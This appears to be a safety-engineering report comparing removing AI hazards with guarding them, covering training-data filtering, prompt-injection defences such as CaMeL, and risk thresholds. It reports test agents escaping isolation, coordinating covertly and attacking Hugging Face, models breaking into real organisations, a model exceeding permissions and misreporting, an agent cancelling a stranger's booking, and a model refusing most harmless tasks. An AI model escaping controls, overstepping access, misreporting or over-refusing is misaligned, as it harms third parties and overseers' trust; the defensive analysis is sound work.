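The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of harmless multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, against 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the ordinary multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but, through knowledge or guessing, still did better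 than models treated with the best unlearning-style method.

O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtering caused no overall loss on tests of non-biological knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. But they trained their models only until the unfiltered one got half the WMDP-Bio questions right, and the models are weaker than other downloadable models of their size. The experiment does not show what this kind of filter would do to a leading model.

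Chen and colleagues got a smaller effect. Filtering reduced accuracy on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the margin above chance fell from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points. They correctly describe this as a 33% reduction, but two-thirds of the measurable ability remained, so the filter did not eliminate the hazard. At the filter setting they chose, they found no significant loss in chemistry and biology, general knowledge, prose, code or mathematics, though the mathematics results were noisy.

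Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how much ability filtering removed by comparing them with unfiltered models trained with less computing. Their largest model trained with marked tokens replaced was about as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents was less effective, equivalent to reducing the computing by a factor of about 30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams. It lost a little ability in biology and no measurable ability in other subjects.

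The paper also tests the models on questions that patients commonly search for. The token-filtered model gave correct answers 10 or 20 times less often (the paper gives both figures). One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

Rathi and Radford found that a model kept ignorant of a subject by token filtering can still recognise the subject and learn to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, the model with replaced tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and answered ordinary requests normally. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

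Even the best classifier in the study disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and the filter quickly became much less effective when more label errors were deliberately added. Developers can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this makes the model worse at everything, and only a larger model can recover some of the loss.

In these experiments, filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse, because a very capable model could learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the same question as unresolved, along with whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data.

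### Training the model again

Some developers publish a model's weights (its parameters), so anyone can download the model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on text of their choice. Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data is supposed to withstand fine-tuning better than other measures, because the model has no suppressed knowledge to recover and must learn the subject from scratch.

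O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times longer than models with the best later-stage protections. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, told the University of Oxford (2025) that a filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". If that were true without qualification, filtering would be rated level F, "Eliminated", in the military matrix.

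Later results do not support such a strong claim. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) again used medicine as the stand-in and measured how much medical text a model needed before it could predict it as well as an unfiltered model. The paper compared four treatments, all of which began with filtering. The table shows the largest models, which have about a billion parameters. The last column gives the increase in error score on biology questions compared with an unfiltered model, so lower is better.

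| Treatment | Medical tokens needed to catch up | Added error in biology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document filtering | 100,000 | 0.44 |
| Token filtering | 230,000 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 150,000 | 1.13 |
| Document filtering, with suppression during pretraining | 2,090,000 | 0.59 |

The model with document filtering caught up after about 100,000 tokens of further training, compared with about 20 billion in pretraining. The best treatment, proposed by Glarou and Jaggi, interrupts pretraining at regular intervals to push the model away from predicting some of the removed documents. With this treatment, catching up took about two million tokens, 20 times as many as with filtering alone but still only one ten-thousandth of the original training.

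The gap between 100,000 tokens and the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used probably comes largely from what each team measured. A model can quickly learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which improves its predictions, and still get factual questions wrong. The models also differed in size and subject. The low figure therefore does not show that a filtered model regains expert knowledge after so little training, though it does make "no basis" too strong a claim.

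Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about protein language models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. These models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins, much as chatbots learn from text. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that left out viral proteins. The larger filtered models were clearly worse than unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but performed about as well on other proteins.

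Further training on the proteins the filter had removed restored almost all the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model, the most expensive recovery cost between $47 and $79 in rented computing. The cost rose with size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models. Further training on non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed, also closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap to the original unfiltered model, depending on the test. These tests measure prediction, not the ability to cause harm, and the researchers do not claim to know how one translates into the other.

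Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the amount of training they tested is "not a very large amount", and they put more weight on the difficulty of getting the text. The WMDP data and questions, which are mostly harmless, cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to collect, though nobody has measured how much harder. The argument is weak for viral proteins, because most of the relevant data is already public.

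A filtered model is like a degreasing bath that holds water but could hold solvent just as well. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer decides what goes into it, and leaving out the dangerous material can fairly count as eliminating the hazard of what the model knows. Once the weights are public, anyone can add that material back. The hazard is absent on the day of release, but whether it stays absent depends on how hard the missing material is to find, which the developer does not control. The same filter could therefore count as step 1 for one release and step 2 for another.

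### Knowledge supplied at use

A model can use information it did not learn in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested the models with and without a passage containing the answer. Models trained on filtered data did well when they had the passage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that search tools can also give a model information that its developer left out of training.

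The precedence rule applies to hazards of the whole system, so a filtered model with a search tool may have a hazard that the same model lacks without one. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little in such cases, because a person could use the search tool directly. That argument is reasonable for a fact that anyone can look up, but less convincing for a technical paper that a novice could not follow without an explanation.

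Rathi and Radford see a partial advantage here, because a model without the background knowledge would have to reason at length about the supplied material, giving a classifier more evidence that something is wrong. This helps only where a company runs the model and can install the classifier. For such companies, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users can access, which would preserve some of its legitimate uses.

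### Facts and tendencies

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which researchers removed toxic or harmful text from the training data and then gave the models ordinary safety training. The filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked models from one of those studies and found that filtering did not consistently make the models more resistant to fine-tuning.

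The researchers suggest that removing material from training data works better when a capability depends on specific knowledge. Details of a laboratory procedure appear in a small share of documents, and a model that never saw them cannot easily work them out. Being rude takes no special knowledge, and some exposure to bad behaviour may help a model recognise it. This explanation fits the results so far, but the researchers present it as speculation.

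If the hypothesis is right, filtering suits some of the dangers in company frameworks much better than others. It suits biological and chemical weapons, which depend on specialised facts. Hacking is harder to filter out because breaking into a system takes skills closely related to those for writing and defending software, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes it as an open question whether filtering can separate the two. OpenAI complained that GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond its permission and did not always report this accurately, a tendency that no small set of documents obviously teaches.

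Chen and colleagues propose removing papers from the training data if they describe how an AI system might deceive its developers or cheat in training. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to this kind of filtering, but neither team tested it.

Replacing true information with false has not worked reliably either. In the last stage of pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models biology papers rewritten to contain errors, hoping to make the models harder to retrain. This often improved the models' scores on the biology questions, perhaps because even false papers familiarised them with the subject.

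### Unlearning and refusal training

Unlearning and refusal training both start with a model that already has the dangerous ability. The case for calling them reduction depends on whether the ability remains in the model afterwards. In one experiment, O'Brien and colleagues continued training their models on general text unrelated to biology, as a business might when adapting a model to its own needs. The filtered models learned no more about the forbidden subject, but the protection quickly failed in models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning-style method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. The new text could not have taught those models the biology, so they must have retained it.

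Refusal training leaves even more of the capability in place, because it does not try to remove any of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports the view that such training acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that the model keeps. Maiwald and colleagues note that jailbreak prompts or a few hundred steps of further training can restore abilities that either method has hidden, at negligible cost.

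An unlearned model can also look safer than a filtered one in tests. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the unlearned model started out much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models. But at the largest size, the model with replaced tokens needed 13 times as much medical text as the unlearned model to catch up with an unfiltered model, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much. A developer that measured only the model's ability at release would therefore choose the treatment that is easiest to reverse.

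Ziosi and colleagues also warn that fragile measures can create unjustified confidence and lead to a deployment decision that the true reduction in risk does not support. They count the durability of unlearning among the problems on which researchers have no consensus.

Reduction still has value, especially for a model that stays on the developer's computers, where outsiders cannot retrain it freely. It can also help against attacks that filtering does not stop. In the test with supplied passages, which contained the answer, models with circuit breaking mostly failed to use it, while models with filtering alone used it easily. O'Brien and colleagues got the best results across their attacks by combining filtering with circuit breaking, although none of their models withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

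## Removing access, tools and uses from an AI product

A model with no dangerous knowledge can still cause harm through the systems it can access. Lu and Bengio retell an ABC News report about an Australian who asked his AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent cancelled the reservation of the first person on the list, which moved its user up to third, and could not restore it when he asked. Filtering the training data would not have helped, because cancelling a booking takes no special knowledge. Blocking the agent from changing bookings, or having the gym's system check who was changing them, would have prevented the harm.

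For an AI product, the equivalent of replacing the solvent is therefore often leaving out a tool, a data source or a network connection. This may also remove what customers wanted the product for.

### Prompt injection and the Rule of Two

Prompt injection means hiding hostile instructions in material that an assistant reads, such as an email or a web page. The assistant may follow them as if they came from its user. An outsider can steal private data this way only if the assistant reads material from strangers, can reach private data and can send data out, a combination the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

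Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the three properties within a session. Meta defines the third property more broadly than Willison does, to include changing anything, such as making a payment, as well as sending data out. If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does.

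Meta's main example is an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which reads a user's inbox and sends replies. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, or run it in a test environment with no real data. Alternatively, the developer could let it write only to trusted recipients, or send a message only after the user approves the draft.

Meta counts each of these measures as dropping a property, though they vary widely in strength. Only the test environment removes the property completely, but an email assistant that cannot see its user's email is of little use. Trusting certain senders fails if an attacker breaks into a trusted sender's account. Asking the user to approve drafts is a procedure, the type of safeguard the Department of Defense ranks last, and Meta warns that users may confirm a warning without thinking. A developer can therefore comply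 with the Rule of Two either by eliminating a hazard or by guarding against it.

Removing access limits the product less in another of Meta's examples, an assistant that researches topics on the web. It has to read strangers' pages and send requests to arbitrary sites, but it doesn't need the user's accounts, so the developer can run its browser in an isolated environment without the user's logins. Meta also allows an agent to change which two properties it has during a session, if it does so safely. For example, an agent could start with internet access and then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

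Meta says that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, or against misinformation in its answers. Some of the most popular kinds of product will also be hard to fit within the rule, such as agents that work in the background with nobody around to approve their actions.

### Deciding on the actions before reading the data

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, look for ways to keep all three properties while breaking the link between them. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. They propose more limited agents, designed so that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material cannot trigger any action with harmful consequences.

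They describe six designs. The last column gives what hostile material can still do under each.

| Design | How it works | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little, because the model reads no outside data |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything | Outside text can change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
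| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A hostile document can get itself misclassified |
| Dual model | One model has tools but never reads outside text; another reads it but has no tools | The reading model can return corrupted text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, and software then runs it on the data | Outside text can change the data that the program handles |
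| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Hostile text in the retrieved material |

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. With a fixed plan, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then sending one email to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry cannot add a step or change the address, but it can corrupt the text the boss receives.

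How much usefulness a product loses this way depends on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little, because strangers' messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. An assistant that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer check whether its first results answer the question. Limiting a file-sorting assistant to a fixed list of commands removes most of the benefit of using a language model. Using a separate model to examine each file keeps more of that benefit, and a hostile file can then affect only how the assistant treats that file.

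They reach these conclusions by reasoning through ten cases. For one of the designs, code-then-execute, several teams have also measured the costs.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) implements the code-then-execute design. A "privileged" model receives only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A second, "quarantined" model reads emails and documents but cannot use tools. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program, calls the tools and passes results between them without showing the results to the privileged model.

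Outside text can still corrupt a value that a fixed program uses, such as a recipient's address. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL's interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy and allows or denies the call. A policy could forbid emailing private data to anyone who lacks permission to read it.

An assistant running on CaMeL still reads strangers' messages, reaches private data and sends email, so the developer has not removed any of the three properties. CaMeL is closer to an engineered feature, the third step in the military ranking, than to elimination. Unlike a classifier, it does not have to recognise hostile text. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend this kind of arrangement, in which simpler components guard the AI and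 engineers trust the AI as little as possible. They also note that removing fuel and ignition sources can eliminate a fire hazard, whereas adding a fire suppression system creates a new hazard, that the suppression system fails. CaMeL adds a similar hazard, because its interpreter and policies can fail.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the planted attacks in its original test on AgentDojo, a public set of office-type tasks, while keeping "comparable task performance". Later tests support the security claim but show higher costs.

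In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL let through none of 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while two rival defences each completed 59. One of those defences was the paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, and the team had to adapt CaMeL to run it, so the comparison may understate how well CaMeL performs.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on tasks that a coordinating agent splits among several specialised agents. On one set of 112 professional tasks, running each agent on CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, the loss was 13.4 points. One reason for the loss is that the privileged model has to write its program before seeing any results, so it must know in advance what form each tool's output will take. Stronger models seem better at planning under this restriction,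 which suggests that the loss may shrink as models improve.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested security on their own multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks for each model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded with it. CaMeL reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%, but GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it. On this test, a developer who added CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would have had fewer tasks completed and no measurable gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this doesn't show GPT-5.5 is immune, because the benchmark may lack the attacks that would work on it.

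### What CaMeL leaves open

The attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL all used the same gap. One agent correctly treated a piece of outside text as data but then passed it to another agent inside an instruction, and the second agent treated the whole message as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any system with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data has this gap, so some user request will let outside data shape an agent's plan. The proof assumes only that users can ask for fairly ordinary combinations of steps.

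The designers' fix is to send instructions and data between agents separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against this version. It lowered scores on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. The designers had to change the system's structure to close the gap, because improving each agent separately would not have been enough.

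Another gap is harder to close. A user may ask an assistant to read a document and do whatever it says. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL's designers exclude this case from the attacks they try to stop. Separating instructions from data cannot help when the user wants the assistant to treat the data as instructions. The same paper reports that with policy checks off, 138 of 141 attempts in one category of attack succeeded against one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. But Peters-Gill and colleagues saw almost no successful attacks when they ran CaMeL without policies, so the result depends heavily on which attacks a test includes.

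*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three weaknesses: CaMeL trusts the user's first request, an attacker can still manipulate its output, and information can leak indirectly through side channels. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a version for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. This version added 1.88 times the undefended agent's text processing. A stronger set of checks raised the total to 6.57 times, and some manipulations of what appeared on the screen still got through. Widening the checks to catch more of them also blocked more legitimate work.

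### Attack rates for defended agents

Most developers keep the agent's access and train the model to resist hostile instructions, often adding classifiers. In practice this is the threshold approach, although the companies publish attack rates without stating what rate would be too high.

Attack success rates have fallen quickly. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, in which an attacker with 200 tries succeeded 57.1% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen, even with safeguards on. No attack succeeded in constrained coding tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, used 1,130 known attacks supplied by the security firm Gray Swan to estimate that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 2.0% of the time without added safeguards. In a separate coding test, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each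 of 40 scenarios, and 0.18% of the 8,000 attempts (about 14) succeeded with safeguards on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 browser agents failed in all 129 test scenarios.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts, with safeguards on, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Setting | Attacker's tries | Success |
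| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks, no added safeguards | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, safeguards on | 200 per scenario | 4 of 40 scenarios |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks, safeguards on | 15 | 8.5% |

The rows are not a ranking of the models, because Anthropic and OpenAI used different collections of Gray Swan attacks and made different choices about safeguards. OpenAI's collection was larger and included newer attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both companies' results, scored 20.0% on Anthropic's set and 27.0% on OpenAI's.

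The coding risk looks negligible per attempt, at a 0.18% success rate, but a persistent attacker eventually succeeded in 4 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers its test harsher than real conditions, because the attacker practised on the test scenarios and real attackers risk detection each time they try. But the attacker had practised on earlier models, so it may have missed weaknesses specific to Opus 5.

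Some Anthropic products combine a safeguard that inspects incoming material with one that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic says an attacker has to defeat both independently, but the benefit is smaller if the same cause can defeat both.

The case for keeping access and defending it is that the product stays useful. Opus 5 can read email, search private files and send replies without the planning restrictions that made CaMeL fail ordinary tasks. But refusals can also make a product less useful. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5, it refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the test environment with attacks.

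If an AI product has no access to something, nobody has to estimate how well a defence protects it. A research assistant that cannot open the user's accounts cannot be made to steal from them, even by a newly invented attack. Removing access also guards against errors that no attacker caused. When OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, GPT-6 Astra exposed data improperly in 4.3% of the relevant tests. A policy on when to ask the user for approval lowered the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model, from 14.1% to 8.8%, but made no clear difference for Astra, whose rate with the policy was 4.5%.

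### Network access in testing

The incidents of July 2026 happened on test machines, where no customer needed an outside connection. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on cybersecurity exercises in an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. According to Lu and Bengio, the agents escaped through a package-installation service, which they had also used to leave notes for one another even though they were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

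When the service stopped working in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the message board. The agents made a new one because they still shared the service. Giving each test its own copy of the service would have removed the channel between the agents, and loading the necessary packages beforehand might have removed the need for any outside connection. Both would have taken more preparation, but they seem to be feasible alternatives as the precedence rule uses the term.

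Monitoring did not make up for the open connection. According to Lu and Bengio, an OpenAI team noticed some unauthorised communication and internet access in late May but did not understand what it meant. Security monitoring did not prompt a wider investigation until 19 July.

Anthropic reported a different failure, in cybersecurity exercises run with outside companies. Its models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Anthropic found the incidents only when it looked back through its records.

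On paper, the hazard did not exist in these tests, so a safety engineer using the military matrix could have rated it "Eliminated". The military process also requires programmes to verify that their measures work. Testers could have checked from inside each machine whether it could reach an outside address. Elimination still has to be verified, although it is easier to verify than a classifier's success rate.

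The models' own judgement was an unreliable substitute. Lu and Bengio report that one older Claude model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped.

The GPT-6 Astra system card lists what OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face attack and after concluding that Astra might reach the Critical level. The right-hand column classifies each change by its effect on an agent's ability to reach the outside world.

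| OpenAI's change | Effect on outside access |
| --- | --- |
| Stricter isolation | Removes or narrows it |
| Encrypting saved copies of the model and restricting who can use them | None; this protects the model from theft |
| Monitoring all work with tools, including the model's reasoning, and alerting staff who can stop it | Leaves it in place and adds a warning |
| Alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use | Leaves it in place but keeps out models that fail |
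| A period of restricted internal use before wider access | Limits it for a time |
| Pausing work that did not meet the new rules | Removes it until the work complies |

Several of these changes delayed work. OpenAI restarted its paused large training run on 28 August but said it was still holding back some smaller ones. OpenAI had narrowed the agents' routes to the internet without closing all of them. The agent that reached a public chatbot on 20 September was in a run that was supposed to be offline.

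OpenAI was also slow to act on the monitoring alert in that incident, which is why monitoring is not a substitute for removing the connection. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a generic AI company using Leveson's STPA and two related methods. They found that delays in monitoring and intervention can make an otherwise sound control useless, and they question whether a 30-minute delay is short enough for agents that act quickly.

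They also found that, in the published material they examined, companies describe access controls and lists of permitted commands but do not say who is responsible for the policies behind them. Reviewers check each change separately, so nobody may notice that many small, reasonable exceptions have together restored an agent's removed access. Keeping a connection removed therefore requires someone whose job is to refuse to restore it. Their scenario is a composite based on public documents, so it does not show that any particular company has this problem.

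### Withdrawing a use

A company can also stop offering a use of its product before a law bans it. Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025. Accounts that the company treats as belonging to minors no longer have this function, and users can't bring it back by rewording a message. The age check is now the weak point, because a teenager who passes as an adult still has the full service.

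OpenAI lets teenagers keep chatting but changes how the model behaves. For users it knows or predicts to be under 18, it trains GPT-6 Astra not to engage in romantic roleplay or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Other safeguards limit some sensitive content and encourage breaks during long sessions. The approach is refusal training with added filters, and it depends on identifying minors correctly.

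The two approaches rely on different evidence. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of its tests for younger users, which include emotional reliance and self-harm. It chose especially hard conversations for these tests and warns that the results do not show how often problems occur in ordinary use. Character.AI does not need such a score for conversations that its younger users can no longer have, but it would need to know whether those users are better off. Its own records cannot show this if those users have moved to another chatbot.

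Limits on image editing are nearer to OpenAI's approach. In January 2026, xAI restricted how Grok could edit pictures of real people, after users had made it produce sexualised images of them. The editing function remained, so the system has to determine whether a picture shows a real person and whether the requested change is acceptable. Removing the function for all photographs of people would also block harmless edits, such as brightening a family portrait. Outsiders can test the narrower limit by requesting forbidden edits, which can prove that the filter sometimes fails but not that it blocks every forbidden edit.

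Anthropic draws a similar line in cybersecurity. It lets Claude Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which a program's developers usually have, but its safeguards block the same search in compiled programs, where attackers more often look. These safeguards restrict how the model is used without removing its ability to do either kind of search.

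## Whether a numeric tolerance approves an avoidable hazard

A developer that could remove a risky function from an AI product will often prefer to keep the function and guard it. The case that a numeric limit would not stop this developer is a short argument:

1. A threshold rule approves any design whose estimated risk is at or below the limit.
2. Some designs that keep a removable hazard have an estimated risk at or below the limit.
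3. So a threshold rule approves some designs whose hazards their makers could have removed.

The third statement follows from the other two, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. It describes only what the rule permits, and the permission may sometimes be right, for instance if removing the hazard would introduce a worse one.

### Whether meeting the number is enough

The opening statement is true of the pure threshold rule by definition, but false of many real regimes because they attach further duties to the number. A British employer whose risks are below HSE's upper limit still has to make them as low as reasonably practicable. In Bloomfield and Rushby's account of how engineers build critical systems, the safety requirements include both acceptable failure rates and "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection. Their example is the aviation rule that no single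 fault may cause a catastrophe.

A numeric tolerance can approve an avoidable hazard unless a further duty makes somebody compare the design with its alternatives. Defence in depth does not require that comparison, because a manufacturer can satisfy it by adding a second computer and leaving in place the hazard that both computers control. ALARP does require the comparison, although cost can excuse a firm from acting on it.

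AI companies' frameworks add duties such as safety margins, monitoring and internal reviews, but none of the five described earlier requires the developer to look for a design without the hazard. If a government wrote a numeric limit into those frameworks and changed nothing else, they could still allow an avoidable hazard whose risk fell below the limit, as the pure threshold rule does.

### An email assistant that passes

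Whether a removable hazard can meet a numeric limit depends on the limit and on the estimated risk. The figures in this example are invented. An assistant reads and answers email for customers who together receive 10 million messages a day. One message in 100,000 is hostile, meaning it contains hidden instructions to send the customer's private data to a thief. A classifier stops 99% of the hostile messages. The regulator tolerates one theft per million messages.

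> Thefts per day = 10,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1

The regulator approves the assistant because its rate of one theft in 10 million messages is a tenth of the tolerance. The assistant will then cause about 365 thefts a year. The regulator would also approve a worse classifier that let through ten thefts a day.

The developer could instead sell a version that sorts and summarises mail but cannot send any. The surrounding software would also have to block links and images, since either could carry data to an outside address. A hostile message could still distort a summary, but it could not send the customer's data to a thief. Both versions pass the test, so they are equally acceptable under the threshold rule, although the version that can send mail causes 365 more thefts a year.

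Whether the second version is a real alternative depends on what the customer wants. It is enough for a customer who wants a morning digest, but not for one who wants the assistant to answer routine mail. For that customer, the developer would have to look at architectural defences that fix an email's recipient before the assistant reads anything from strangers. So the hazard is avoidable for some customers and perhaps not for others, while the threshold rule gives the same answer for all of them.

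A stricter limit changes the result. If h is the share of messages that are hostile and m is the share of hostile messages that the classifier misses, the risk per message is h × m. The assistant passes if m ≤ T/h, where T is the limit.

| Limit per message | Highest miss rate that passes | Classifier that misses 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1 million | 10% | Approve |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | Approve, with nothing to spare |
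| 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | Refuse |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01% | Refuse |

Suppose no classifier can stop 9,999 out of 10,000 hostile messages. At a limit of 1 in a billion, only the version that cannot send anything would pass, so the threshold rule would give the same result as the precedence rule. But the regulator would also be refusing a mail-sending assistant to people who need one and have no substitute, because a numeric limit alone does not distinguish a hazard that nobody knows how to remove from one that the developer chose to keep.

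The estimate also depends on how often thieves attack. If they learn that the method is profitable and send 20 times as many hostile messages, the assistant causes 20 thefts a day, or one per 500,000 messages, and fails a test it passed before, even though the product has not changed. The version that cannot send mail passes in both cases.

### Per message, per customer or per year

The regulator also has to choose a unit. Suppose the assistant has 200,000 customers who each receive 50 messages a day.

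| Limit | Result for the assistant that sends mail | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 theft per million messages | 1 per 10 million | Approve |
| 1 in 100 per customer per year | About 1 in 550 | Approve |
| 1 in 1,000 per customer per year | About 1 in 550 | Refuse |
| 1 theft per year across the whole service | 365 | Refuse |

The product and its classifier are the same in every row. A limit of 1 in a million per message allows a customer who receives 50 messages a day, or 18,250 a year, a yearly risk of about 1 in 55, even though it sounds far stricter than a limit of 1 in 1,000. To meet a limit of one theft a year across the service, the classifier could miss only 1 hostile message in 36,500.

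A per-message limit also doesn't account for growth. If the service expanded to a billion messages a day, it would cause 100 thefts a day and still meet the limit by the same margin. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks in everyday AI may become intolerable when companies replicate them on a vast scale.

A yearly total rises as a company grows, but a limit on it is lenient with small firms. A start-up that handled 10,000 messages a day with the same classifier would expect about one theft every three years, so it would pass a limit that the larger company fails by a factor of 365, even though each of its customers would face the same risk as the larger company's customers. A regulator could limit both the risk per customer and the total, much as HSE has one limit for individual risk and another for large accidents. The version of the assistant that cannot send mail would pass in whichever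 unit the regulator picks, so its developer has no reason to argue for a convenient one.

### When the analysis itself is wrong

These verdicts all treat the estimate as correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much a small chance of error can matter when an estimate is very low. An analyst who reports a probability of catastrophe has worked out how likely it is if the analysis is sound. Write X for the catastrophe, A for the analysis being sound and ¬A for it being flawed. Then:

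> P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

P(X|A) is the figure in the analyst's report. The second half of the formula is the risk that comes from the analysis being flawed.

Suppose a developer estimates the risk at 1 in a million, but the regulator thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The possible flaw adds 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000, to the risk. The total is about 1 in 90,000, eleven times the developer's figure. If the limit is 1 in a million, the developer's estimate meets it but the regulator's does not.

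Making the estimate more impressive barely helps:

| Risk in the developer's report | Risk after allowing for a flawed analysis |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 9,100 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 100,000 |

The total risk cannot fall below 1 in 100,000 until someone reduces the chance of a flaw or the damage a flaw would do. A safeguard that cut the reported risk from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion would lower the total risk by about 9%.

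Ord and colleagues collect evidence on whether 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of serious error. Researchers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong in 1 to 2% of drug administrations. These figures only suggest an order of magnitude, because none of them comes from risk assessments, for which no reliable error statistics exist.

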